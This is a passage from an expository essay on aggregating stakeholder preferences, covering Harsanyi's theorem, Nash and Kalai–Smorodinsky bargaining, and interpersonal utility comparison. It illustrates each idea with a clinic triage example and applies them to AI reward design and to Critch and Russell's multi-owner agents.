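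Mongin and Pivato point out that Harsanyi saw in 1955 that each observer would arrive at their own set of weights. Harsanyi later suggested choosing the units of people's utilities so that all the weights become equal. This is always possible, since doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, but it replaces the question of which weights to use with the question of which units to use. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice of units.

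### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the group obeys the expected utility axioms. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good, to which two people, A and B, have equal claims. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If the government is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to A. Many people would say the toss is better, because it gives B a chance.

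A court has taken this view too. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality. The first reason conflicts with the theorem, but Harsanyi could have accepted the second, because corrupt decisions have bad consequences that a weighted sum can count.

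Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a government which values the toss for its own sake could never stop tossing, because once A has won, another toss would again be fairer than giving A the good. Epstein and Segal answer that a sensible government takes into account that A and B have already had their chance. They illustrate this with two people who share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units of money add 3. The government maximises the product of the two expected utilities, so it tosses a coin for health and plans to give each person one unit of money.

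Suppose person 1 wins. If the government now maximises the product u₁u₂, it abandons the original plan and gives all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. To keep to the plan, it must maximise u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where the extra terms reflect what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The planned split then scores 172 and the alternative 156. The reply works, but it requires the government to keep taking into account outcomes that could have happened and didn't. A reward that scores each output of an AI system separately does not take them into account.

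Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature", which already distributes talents and health at random. Epstein and Segal reply that their government randomises only between options it considers equally good, and that nature's lottery may already have given everyone their chance. But they don't specify when a government should start counting chances, and without that starting point we can't use the theory to determine whether a particular patient is still owed a chance.

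Epstein and Segal replace independence with a weaker symmetry condition and the assumption that the group sometimes strictly prefers to randomise. They prove that group utility must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example, for two people, is the product of their expected utilities. Another rises with the average utility and falls with the variance across people, so it penalises inequality directly.

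Harsanyi's defenders can also describe the outcomes more fully. If B resents being passed over without a chance, "A gets the good after a toss" and "A gets the good without a toss" are different outcomes. B's utility is higher in the first, so a weighted sum can rank it higher without violating any axiom. If neither A nor B cares about the procedure, the unanimity premise requires the group to be indifferent too, and anyone who still thinks the toss is fairer has to reject part of the theorem.

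### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi believed that the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which nobody had shown to measure well-being. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) made the objection widely known among economists.

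Mongin and Pivato explain that if a positive utility function U ranks a person's lotteries correctly, so does its cube. U is special only because the utility it assigns to a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to a certain $500. Their utility then rises more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. This difference only restates their preference for the gamble and doesn't show how much satisfaction each $500 brings.

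Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show what difference this can make. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. In the first outcome, two people each have a well-being of 5. In the second, one person has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is the same in both, but the utilities add up to 4.47 in the first and 3.16 in the second, so the theorem's sum favours equality. Philosophers call this prioritarianism, because gains count for more when they go to people who are worse off. When everyone is treated equally, the theorem therefore implies that if it is right for a person to be cautious in gambles with their own well-being, it is right for the group to avoid inequality in well-being to the same degree.

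Critics sometimes overstate the objection. Mongin and Pivato note that it shows only that utility might not measure well-being, and that extra assumptions could connect the two. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, goes further in Harsanyi's defence, arguing, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk summarise it, that amounts of well-being may be indeterminate until we choose a way to measure them. Similarly, calling one box twice the size of another could mean that it has twice the length, surface area or volume. Preferences over lotteries give us one natural way to measure well-being.

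Other methods have their own assumptions. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many people in one state of health would balance one person in another. This method already adds well-being across people, so it can't provide independent support for doing so.

Despite this objection, if the premises hold, the group must still rank lotteries by some weighted sum of utilities, whatever those utilities measure. But the clinic can't claim that equal weights on its two 0-to-1 scales maximise total well-being, because moving from the hopeless policy to the perfect one might save a patient's life but only spare a manager some complaints.

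### People with different beliefs

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. When people disagree about them, the theorem becomes an impossibility result. Mongin and Pivato present it for two people who each have their own utility function and probabilities, and who rank at least one pair of options the same way. If their utility functions differ, the group can satisfy all the premises only if their probabilities are identical.

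To see why, suppose there are two people and two possible states of the world. The group's expected utility has two terms, each the probability of a state times the group's utility in it. The weighted sum has four, because each person contributes their own probability times their own utility in each state. If the two people assign the same probabilities, we can factor them out and get Harsanyi's sum. If they have the same utilities, we can factor those out instead and average their probabilities. If both differ, neither simplification works.

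In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what this means for a machine with two owners. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, in effect a bet on the colour, to an even split, which gives them 20 each.

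A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Once it sees the cake, the colour no longer affects either owner's utility, so it makes the same comparison for either colour. If Alice's share of the total weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 they split it, and above 2/3 Alice gets it all. Whatever the weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

The remedy is to apply the weights before the robot looks, and let each owner use their own probabilities. The robot then maximises

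w₁ × (Alice's expected utility by her beliefs) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility by his beliefs).

In this sum, the terms for a red cake are 0.9w₁ times Alice's utility and 0.1w₂ times Bob's. So if the weights start out equal and the cake is red, the robot should act as though Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. In general, the robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some starting weights. If the owners share their beliefs, the ratio between their weights stays the same and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

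The clinic could do the same. Suppose patients think there is an 80% chance of an early flu season and managers think 40%, and that the timing has no effect on how well the policies score. With equal starting weights, an early season makes the patients' weight twice the managers', so the system uses Careful. A late season makes it a third of the managers', so the system uses Fast. Patients expect a utility of 0.68 and managers expect 0.58, and both prefer this arrangement to Balanced.

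It is less clear that they should get it. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the cake. Whatever probability an onlooker assigns to red, the bet yields a total utility of 30, while an even split yields 40. The unanimity premise seems compelling when people want the same thing for compatible reasons, but Alice and Bob want the bet for contradictory reasons, and a group could reasonably refuse it. Mongin and Pivato distinguish groups that respect people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved from groups that judge the final results. A group can do both if its members share the same probabilities, but otherwise it has to choose or compromise.

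Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes a move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second owner had given that run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so their weight relative to the first owner's had shrunk to about 17% of its initial value. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first owner's weight immediately fell to zero.

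A weight of zero is harsh, because someone who is completely certain and turns out to be wrong once permanently loses all influence, however reasonable their goals are. Desai and colleagues also estimated what the second owner, who lost influence, would expect at each step, using 100 simulated runs in the world that owner believed in. The owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then dropped sharply, which would give the owner a reason to switch the agent off.

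*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists more unsolved problems. People may misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and someone with evidence the others haven't seen may want to trade it for a larger weight. Pareto-optimality is also a weak standard, since a policy that serves one person and ignores another can satisfy it.

Different attitudes to the future cause a related problem, even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* applies Harsanyi's theorem to this case. If one person values each successive period half as much as the last and another values it 90% as much, equal weights today become 0.125 and 0.729 after three periods. A system that carries out today's plan must then give the second person almost six times the weight of the first. A reward that depends only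 on the present situation can't do this, because it doesn't take into account how far the plan has run.

### Accuracy and fairness as stakeholders

Some authors have applied the theorem to criteria instead of people. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Measures of Accuracy and Fairness in Prediction Algorithms*, imagines one person who cares only about a particular measure of accuracy, another who cares only about a particular measure of fairness, and so on. Kinney argues that if all these imaginary people are indifferent between two lotteries, the overall evaluation should rate them equally. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall score must then be a weighted sum of the measures. Kinney leaves the weights to public deliberation.

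Kinney considers the objection that a group might prefer one of two lotteries even if every member is indifferent between them, because the other lottery could leave someone very badly off. Kinney replies that this matters for real people, because gains to others can't compensate for their losses, but that we don't owe the same concern to an imaginary person who cares only about one accuracy score.

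Kinney illustrates the approach with COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it gave Black defendants an average risk of about 44% and others about 29%, so its fairness score is −0.145. Its accuracy score is −0.459, and a perfect score on either scale is 0. Suppose a hypothetical rival scores −0.050 for fairness and −0.500 for accuracy. If the scores are used directly as utilities, the rival is better when fairness has more than about 30% of the weight.

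Applying the theorem to criteria instead of people changes what the unanimity premise means. It now requires indifference between two coin tosses, one that makes accuracy and fairness both high or both low, and one that makes one high and the other low. This is the test for additive independence, and people's preferences may well fail it. An algorithm that assigns everyone the same risk treats all groups alike but gives a court no useful information, so someone might value fairness only in an algorithm that is also accurate. Kinney responds that the sum can include utility functions for combinations of measures. It can, but if every combination has its own term, requiring a "weighted sum" excludes very little.

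### An AI that serves everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The proposal needs a way to combine what different people would want. Mennen argues in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* that the AI must maximise a weighted sum, because any alternative risks a choice that everyone opposes.

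Mennen assumes that the AI follows any unanimous strict preference, and that there are two options, C and D, where everyone prefers C to D. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Then everyone prefers a mixture of A with a small chance of C to a mixture of B with the same chance of D. But if that chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the second mixture. So even an AI that has its own preferences only where everyone is indifferent will sometimes go against a unanimous strict preference.

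Mennen uses this to argue against adding a separate equality term to the AI's objective. The multiplicative group formula with p = 0.25 had this fault when it ranked a coin toss above a policy that both patients and managers preferred. Mennen adds that people's aversion to risk already gives them a reason to value equality. That is only partly convincing, since someone who knows they will be rich has no risk to avoid.

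Readers of the post raised several of the objections above. Mennen replied to the one about differing beliefs that the AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, and that unanimity should refer to what people would want if they shared its estimates. This restores the theorem but sets aside preferences that people actually have. Another reader pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population. If the AI counts the preferences of whoever exists, people can gain influence by creating others who agree with them.

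One reader gave the example of two agents, one that wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would accept an AI that tosses a fair coin, which gives each a 50% chance, but each would reject an AI that was certain to make only what the other wants. No weighted sum of their utilities can rank the toss above both certain outcomes. The agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI for the winner, but the reader objected that the compromise would then come from the coin rather than the AI's utility function. The weighted sum leaves out the 30% chance that each agent would have if it refused to cooperate.

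## The Nash bargaining solution and the product of gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) considered two people who can benefit from cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a union, and worked out how much each should expect to get. Economists call the utilities they would get without an agreement the disagreement point. A person's gain is their utility under an agreement minus their utility at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains.

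### Nash's axioms

Nash assumes that both people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Each person's zero goes at the outcome without cooperation, which leaves only the units open. The two can agree on lotteries, so the set of utility pairs available to them is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set is also bounded and includes its own edges. The solution must satisfy three conditions:

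- No available pair of utilities is better for both people.
- If the set looks the same when the two people swap places, they get equal utilities.
- If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

The third condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Later authors usually add a fourth, that changing the unit of a person's utility must not change the agreement. Nash builds this in by treating the units as arbitrary.

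The proof uses that freedom to choose units in which the available pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then sum to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the sum of the two utilities, which close to (1, 1) also raises their product. The pair reached by that step is available because the set is convex, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

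The set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is unchanged when the two people swap places. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would make (1, 1) the solution, because it is the only point with u₁ = u₂ that no other point in the square improves on for both people. The actual set is smaller but contains (1, 1), so by the third condition (1, 1) is its solution too.

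In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it the gains would be 14 and 4. Their total would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences. The two products become 600 and 560, and the trade stays the same, because multiplying one person's gains by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. Under an equal-weight sum, however, Bill would now have to give Jack everything he owns and get at most the pen in return.

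### From a disagreement point to a worst state

Nash's theorem selects one agreement from a set, but a reward has to score every option, and often nobody is bargaining. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for ranking all the possible states of a society. They replaced the disagreement point with a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and showed that any ranking satisfying the axioms must order states by the product of people's gains over that state. This product is known as Nash welfare.

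Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, describe a version of the result for rules that respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two, and never compare one person's utilities with another's. Nash welfare is the only such rule once a worst state is fixed, and no such rule exists without one. Elokda and colleagues also raise each person's gain to a power, which acts as a priority weight.

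The rule has to multiply people's gains rather than add them. If it treats two people alike, gains of (2, 1) are as good as gains of (1, 2). Doubling the scale of the first person's utility can't change this, so (4, 1) must be as good as (2, 2). Both pairs have a product of 4, but their sums are 5 and 4.

At the clinic, we can use the hopeless policy as the worst state. The products are then 0.18 for Fast, 0.08 for Careful and 0.25 for Balanced, so Balanced has the largest product whatever units the two groups use. But suppose that without an agreement the clinic would keep its old paper system, which gives patients a utility of 0.1 and managers 0.4.

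| Policy | Patients' gain | Managers' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Careful | 0.7 | −0.3 | Excluded |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Careful drops out because managers would rather keep the paper system, and Fast now beats Balanced. If the patients' fallback is 0.1, Fast wins whenever the managers' fallback is above about 0.37. Using a product instead of a sum prevents the clinic from changing the winner by changing the unit of a group's utility, but the clinic can still change the winner by moving the fallback from which a group's gains are measured.

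Measuring gains from a remote worst state can reduce the influence of the group with more to fear from it, which is hard to defend as a principle of fairness. Suppose the worst state endangers patients' lives, so that it lies at −9 on their scale, but is no worse for managers than the hopeless policy. The products become 8.28 for Fast, 0.98 for Careful and 4.75 for Balanced. Moving from Fast to Careful now raises the patients' gain by only 7%, from 9.2 to 9.8, while cutting the managers' gain by 89%.

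### Where the highest sum is also an equal split

Nash's solution is closely related to Harsanyi's because, if lotteries are available, the option with the largest product of gains also has the highest weighted sum of utilities for some set of welfare weights.

To see this, let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at Nash's solution, and h₁ and h₂ the gains from any other option. Moving a small fraction of the way from the first to the second changes the logarithm of the product at the rate

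(h₁ − g₁)/g₁ + (h₂ − g₂)/g₂.

This can't be positive, because the product is already as large as possible. Hence

h₁/g₁ + h₂/g₂ ≤ 2.

If each person's welfare weight is 1 divided by their gain at Nash's solution, the weighted gains at that solution add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and no other option has a higher total. The solution also splits the weighted gains equally, with 1 for each person.

The reverse also holds. Suppose that, under some weights, an option has the highest weighted sum of gains and gives each person a weighted gain of 1. With two people, the weighted gains from any other option add up to at most 2, and two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most 1. So the first option has the largest product. The same argument works for any number of people.

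Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, made this a test of any proposed outcome of a game. An outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives an elementary proof that such a scaling exists, and notes that the answer is unique only if "equitable" means exactly equal. If it means only that the worst-off person does as well as possible, many outcomes can pass when there are three people. A small enough weight on one person always makes that person the worst off, and almost any division between the other two is then acceptable.

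At the clinic, with the hopeless policy at zero, the lottery with the largest product selects Fast with probability 0.604 and Careful with probability 0.396. It gives patients an expected utility of 0.4375 and managers 0.583, for a product of 0.255, slightly above the 0.25 for Balanced. The welfare weights are in the ratio 4 to 3, with the larger weight on patients. With weights of 4 and 3, each group's weighted utility is 1.75.

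This is the same ratio at which Harsanyi's sum produced a three-way tie. With these weights, every policy and every lottery between them scores 3.5, so the requirement of an equal split determines the choice. Rachmilevitch notes that Nash's solution always lies between the option with the highest plain sum and the option that gives everyone the same. On the clinic's original scales, those options are Fast and Balanced, and the lottery falls between them.

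Shapley called the comparison of utilities a "nonbasic, derivative concept" in theories of this kind. The weights 4 and 3 result from the calculation, and a different set of policies could produce other weights, so they are not evidence that a patient's gains matter more than a manager's.

Garrabrant considers the product a sensible default when nobody has a principled way to compare utilities, partly because it resists two kinds of utility monster, a being whose utilities dominate the collective choice. Cookie Monster gets all the resources under a sum if each cookie brings him an astronomical utility. Oscar the Grouch gets them under a rule that maximises the lowest utility, because his utilities are always minute. Rescaling one being's utilities doesn't change which option maximises the product, so neither monster gains an advantage from the scale of his utilities. Garrabrant admits that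 the product still requires some way to set each utility's zero point.

### The disagreement point of an AI system

When two traders fail to agree, they keep what they own. If the users of an AI system fail to agree on how it should behave, the outcome is much less obvious. They might have no system, the previous version, or whatever the developer would have chosen alone. Each of these fallbacks gives a different product of gains, and people who do well under one of them have a reason to argue for it.

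Engineers usually choose the disagreement point by convention. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which treats components of a neural network as bargainers, follows earlier work in which disagreement means leaving the network's parameters unchanged. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets several training objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then maximises the product of their improvements over that point. Such conventions are harmless when the bargainers are parts of a network or mathematical objectives, but people can lose a great deal if the baseline is unfair.

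To allocate the fast lanes of a motorway, Elokda and colleagues propose measuring each driver's gain relative to a baseline with no fast lanes. They assume that this baseline is the worst case for everyone, but a driver who rarely gets into the fast lanes might be better off without them. They also describe the history of congestion pricing in Manhattan, which shows how long a status quo can last when some people expect to lose from changing it. William Vickrey first proposed such pricing for New York's subway in 1952, and drivers began paying to enter Manhattan only in 2025.

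This problem grows with the number of stakeholders. If the status quo is the disagreement point, the Nash solution excludes any option that makes even one person slightly worse off, however much it helps everyone else. Among a million users, somebody will probably dislike any change to a chatbot. A designer can avoid this by treating large groups as single stakeholders or by lowering the disagreement point to a worst state, but then maximizing the product no longer guarantees that everyone benefits.

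### Whether bargaining power should count

People can also gain from being able to make disagreement worse for others. With lotteries allowed and the paper system as the fallback, the clinic's largest product of gains gives patients a utility of 0.34 and managers 0.72. Suppose managers can threaten to close the triage desk if talks fail, which would lower the patients' fallback from 0.1 to 0 and leave the managers' fallback unchanged. Patients would then get 0.29 and managers 0.78, even though managers never carry out the threat. Nash's first paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither person can harm the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats.

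To predict what self-interested people will agree to, the theory has to include power. Models of bargaining in which two people take turns making offers give the theory some support. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the more patient person has the advantage in such a model, and that as both become very patient, the advantage of moving first disappears and the result approaches Nash's solution. Real negotiators do worse than this. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), records of human negotiations contain many agreements that both sides could have improved on, and models trained on these records have the same fault.

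The case for counting power is weaker when a designer decides what an AI system should do for people. An agreement that ignored the managers' threat might not last, but a triage system should not serve patients less well because someone can hurt them. A designer who agrees can rule out threats when choosing the disagreement point, but this takes a moral judgment about which fallbacks are legitimate, and that judgment cannot be derived from Nash's axioms.

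### Vetoes, false zeros and broken plans

If anyone's gain is zero, the product is zero, and a person whose gain is close to zero has great influence on it. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that a barely perceptible change for someone who is very badly off could outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, gains of 0.002 and 0.51 have a larger product than gains of 0.001 and 1, so an extra 0.001 for one person justifies a loss of 0.49 for the other. People who want to give priority to the worst off may accept this if zero marks real deprivation, but they have no reason to if it is just the point at which talks broke down.

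The veto also gives people a reason to lie. Nguyen, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2005), in *Decision Making Beyond Arrow's "Impossibility Theorem"*, point out that someone who knows the others' utilities can report 1 for their own favourite option and 0 for everything else. If patients do this at the clinic, Careful is the only policy with a positive product. If managers also do it for Fast, all three products are zero and the rule can't choose between the policies. Nguyen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best in one setting, where people divide a territory without knowing each other's utilities, unless a person considers only the best possible case. Elokda and colleagues note that the product does remove one incentive to exaggerate, because multiplying all of one's utilities by the same number doesn't change which option wins.

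Another objection is that the clinic prefers its lottery to every single policy, because the lottery has a higher product of expected utilities. No expected-utility maximiser could have this preference. If the draw selects Fast, whose product is 0.18, the clinic would rather switch to Balanced, whose product is 0.25. It will therefore abandon its plan unless it commits to the draw in advance. A reward that averages the product over outcomes avoids this problem, since the lottery then scores only 0.14 and the clinic would choose Balanced from the start, but Nash's theorem is about expected utilities and doesn't support averaging products.

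### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution by replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with another axiom. Under the new axiom, a person who can get more than before at every level of the other person's utility must not end up with less.

Nash's solution can fail this test. Suppose two people can have utilities of 0.75 each, or 1 for one and 0 for the other, or any lottery between these. The product of their utilities is largest when each has 0.75. Now suppose they gain an option worth 1 to the first person and 0.7 to the second. This option has the largest product, 0.7, so the second person's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Some lotteries that include the new option would give the second person more than 0.75 and still leave the first with at least 0.75.

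The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In this example the fraction rises from 0.75 to about 0.77 for both people. Changing the unit of anyone's utility has no effect on the solution, because it multiplies that person's gain and their largest possible gain by the same factor.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions for a pie shared by two people. The first person's utility is their share of the pie, while the second is cautious about risk and has a utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the first person two thirds of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first person 0.618 and the second 0.382, so each has a utility of 0.618. The second person's caution reduces their share below half under both solutions, but by less under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

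The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on options that nobody will use. At the clinic, with the hopeless policy at zero, it gives patients 0.47 and managers 0.53. If the clinic withdraws Careful, it can still produce these utilities by mixing Fast with Balanced. But the best remaining policy for patients gives them only 0.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives patients 0.37 and managers 0.67. Nash's solution does not change. A developer who used the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could therefore favour one group by leaving the other group's favourite option off the list.

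### Whether people prefer the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose between the two rules without naming them. Participants read that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each with different effects on three groups, and picked the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waits or journeys, lowered costs or added years of life.

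In one scenario, one proposal saves the first group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The remaining proposal is worse on both measures.

Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. In the area chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area. In the volume chart, the one with the largest product filled the biggest box. Each row of the table covers 102 participants, who gave 216 answers when the rules disagreed and 132 when they agreed. Guessing would give 33%.

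| Chart | Rules disagree: chose largest product | Rules disagree: chose largest sum | Rules agree: chose the proposal with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The product did best with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, so the design of the charts doesn't explain the result. Without charts, many participants seem to have struggled, since only 42% chose the proposal that was best by both rules. A further test without charts, using random amounts from 1 to 101, showed the same preference for the product. Participants also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, although at two sizes of penalty the penalised sum and the product always favoured the same proposal.

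Moore and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when the rules agreed, it did better than chance only when given a description of how to calculate the product. Its answers are therefore weak evidence that it favoured the product for the same reasons people did.

The choice of rule often makes no difference. In Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with values for and against each action, the two rules gave different results in 15% of cases. In data from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, they differed in 0.7%. Moore and colleagues consider these figures rough because the rate depends heavily on how the numbers are set up.

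Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier direct comparison, a 1993 experiment by Ken Binmore and others, who found it harder to push participants towards the answer that maximises the sum. In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared people's ethical judgments with several rules, including the sum and some based on bargaining, and studied whether differences in needs, tastes and beliefs could account for unequal shares. The health department scenarios leave out such differences, so a group that saves $1 might be rich or poor.

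The request for a "compromise" may also have steered participants towards the more equal proposal. More importantly, participants compared dollars, days and years, which are not utilities. Someone who thinks the first $51 off a medical bill matters much more than the next $50 could choose $51 for everyone by adding up utilities, as Harsanyi would. Moore and colleagues themselves note that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but it can't show whether they would still prefer the product if the numbers measured how much each group valued each change.

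## Interpersonal comparison of utility

Unlike amounts of money, different people's utilities have no common unit. The unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, so doubling all the patients' utilities at the clinic leaves their preferences unchanged. But it changes the equal-weight sums from 1.1 for Fast, 1.0 for Balanced and 0.9 for Careful to 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7, so the clinic switches from Fast to Careful.

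Other changes to the patients' utilities change the results of other rules. The table shows which policy has the highest sum, the highest product and the highest minimum of the two groups' utilities. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum is called maximin.

| Patients' utilities | Highest sum | Highest product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Fast | Balanced | Balanced |
| Doubled | Careful | Balanced | Balanced |
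| Multiplied by ten | Careful | Balanced | Fast |
| Raised by 1 | Fast | Fast | Fast |

The patients would make the same choices in all four rows. A rule whose result changes between rows therefore depends on something other than preferences, namely how the patients' numbers compare with the managers'.

### Levels, differences and proportional gains

Greaves and Lederman observe in *Aggregating Extended Preferences* (2016) that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which compares two people's levels of well-being. They also compare differences in well-being, adding that the gap between the queen and the slave was wider than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't.

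Most everyday interpersonal comparisons are between differences in utility, according to Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). If you have a spare concert ticket and wonder which friend would enjoy it most, you are comparing how much each friend would gain. To give it to whichever friend is having the worst year, you would have to compare their levels of utility instead.

Adding utilities across stakeholders requires comparable differences. Moving from Fast to Careful raises patients' utility by 0.6 and lowers managers' utility by 0.8, and we can only subtract one from the other if they are in the same unit. The levels don't have to be comparable, because adding 1 to the patients' utility for every option raises every total equally. Maximin requires comparable levels because we have to identify who is worst off. The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous, though Harsanyi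 notes that Rawls later identified the worst off by their share of basic goods rather than by utility.

The product depends on proportional gains. Moving from Fast to Balanced multiplies the patients' utility by 2.5 and the managers' by 0.56, so the product rises by a factor of 1.39. These factors are the same in any units, but they depend on where each person's zero is. The zero therefore has to mark something real, such as the line between pleasure and pain, which *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) suggests. The rule also treats doubling one person's gain as equal to doubling another's, which is a moral choice.

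If we can compare different people's levels of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, we can also compare differences in their utility, as Harsanyi points out. Suppose we know that a patient is exactly as well off under Fast as a manager is on a bad day, and exactly as well off under Careful as the manager is on a good day. Moving from Fast to Careful must then raise the patient's utility by as much as moving from a bad day to a good one raises the manager's, so we can convert one person's unit into the other's.

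### What each comparison allows

In 1970 Amartya Sen adapted Arrow's conditions to rules that start from utilities, as Keeney did a few years later. Both require that the rule work for any utilities and not obey one person regardless of the others. Sen also requires that the rule follow any unanimous strict preference, rank two options using only people's utilities for those two, and give the same ranking whenever two sets of numbers carry the same information. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) surveys most of the results.

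| What we can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that carry no information | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A new zero and a new unit for each person separately | None |
| Differences | A new zero for each person, but the same change of unit for all | Weighted sums |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Rules that follow one person or position, including maximin |
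| Gains from a fixed zero | A new unit for each person, but no new zeros | Products of gains, if all gains are positive |

Sen proved the impossibility in the first row. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities let us compare the sizes of one person's utility differences only when there are at least three options, and the rule may use only two at a time. Between Fast and Careful, we can rescale the patients' gain of 0.6 to 0.001 or 1,000, and rescale the managers' loss just as freely. This leaves only the direction of each change, which is the same information Arrow started with, so his impossibility result applies again.

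Sen's result rules out a method that derives group rankings from preferences alone for every possible group. It doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns a group with one given set of preferences and leaves the weights open. Mechanical rules for scaling people's utilities avoid the impossibility by using information about more than two options at a time.

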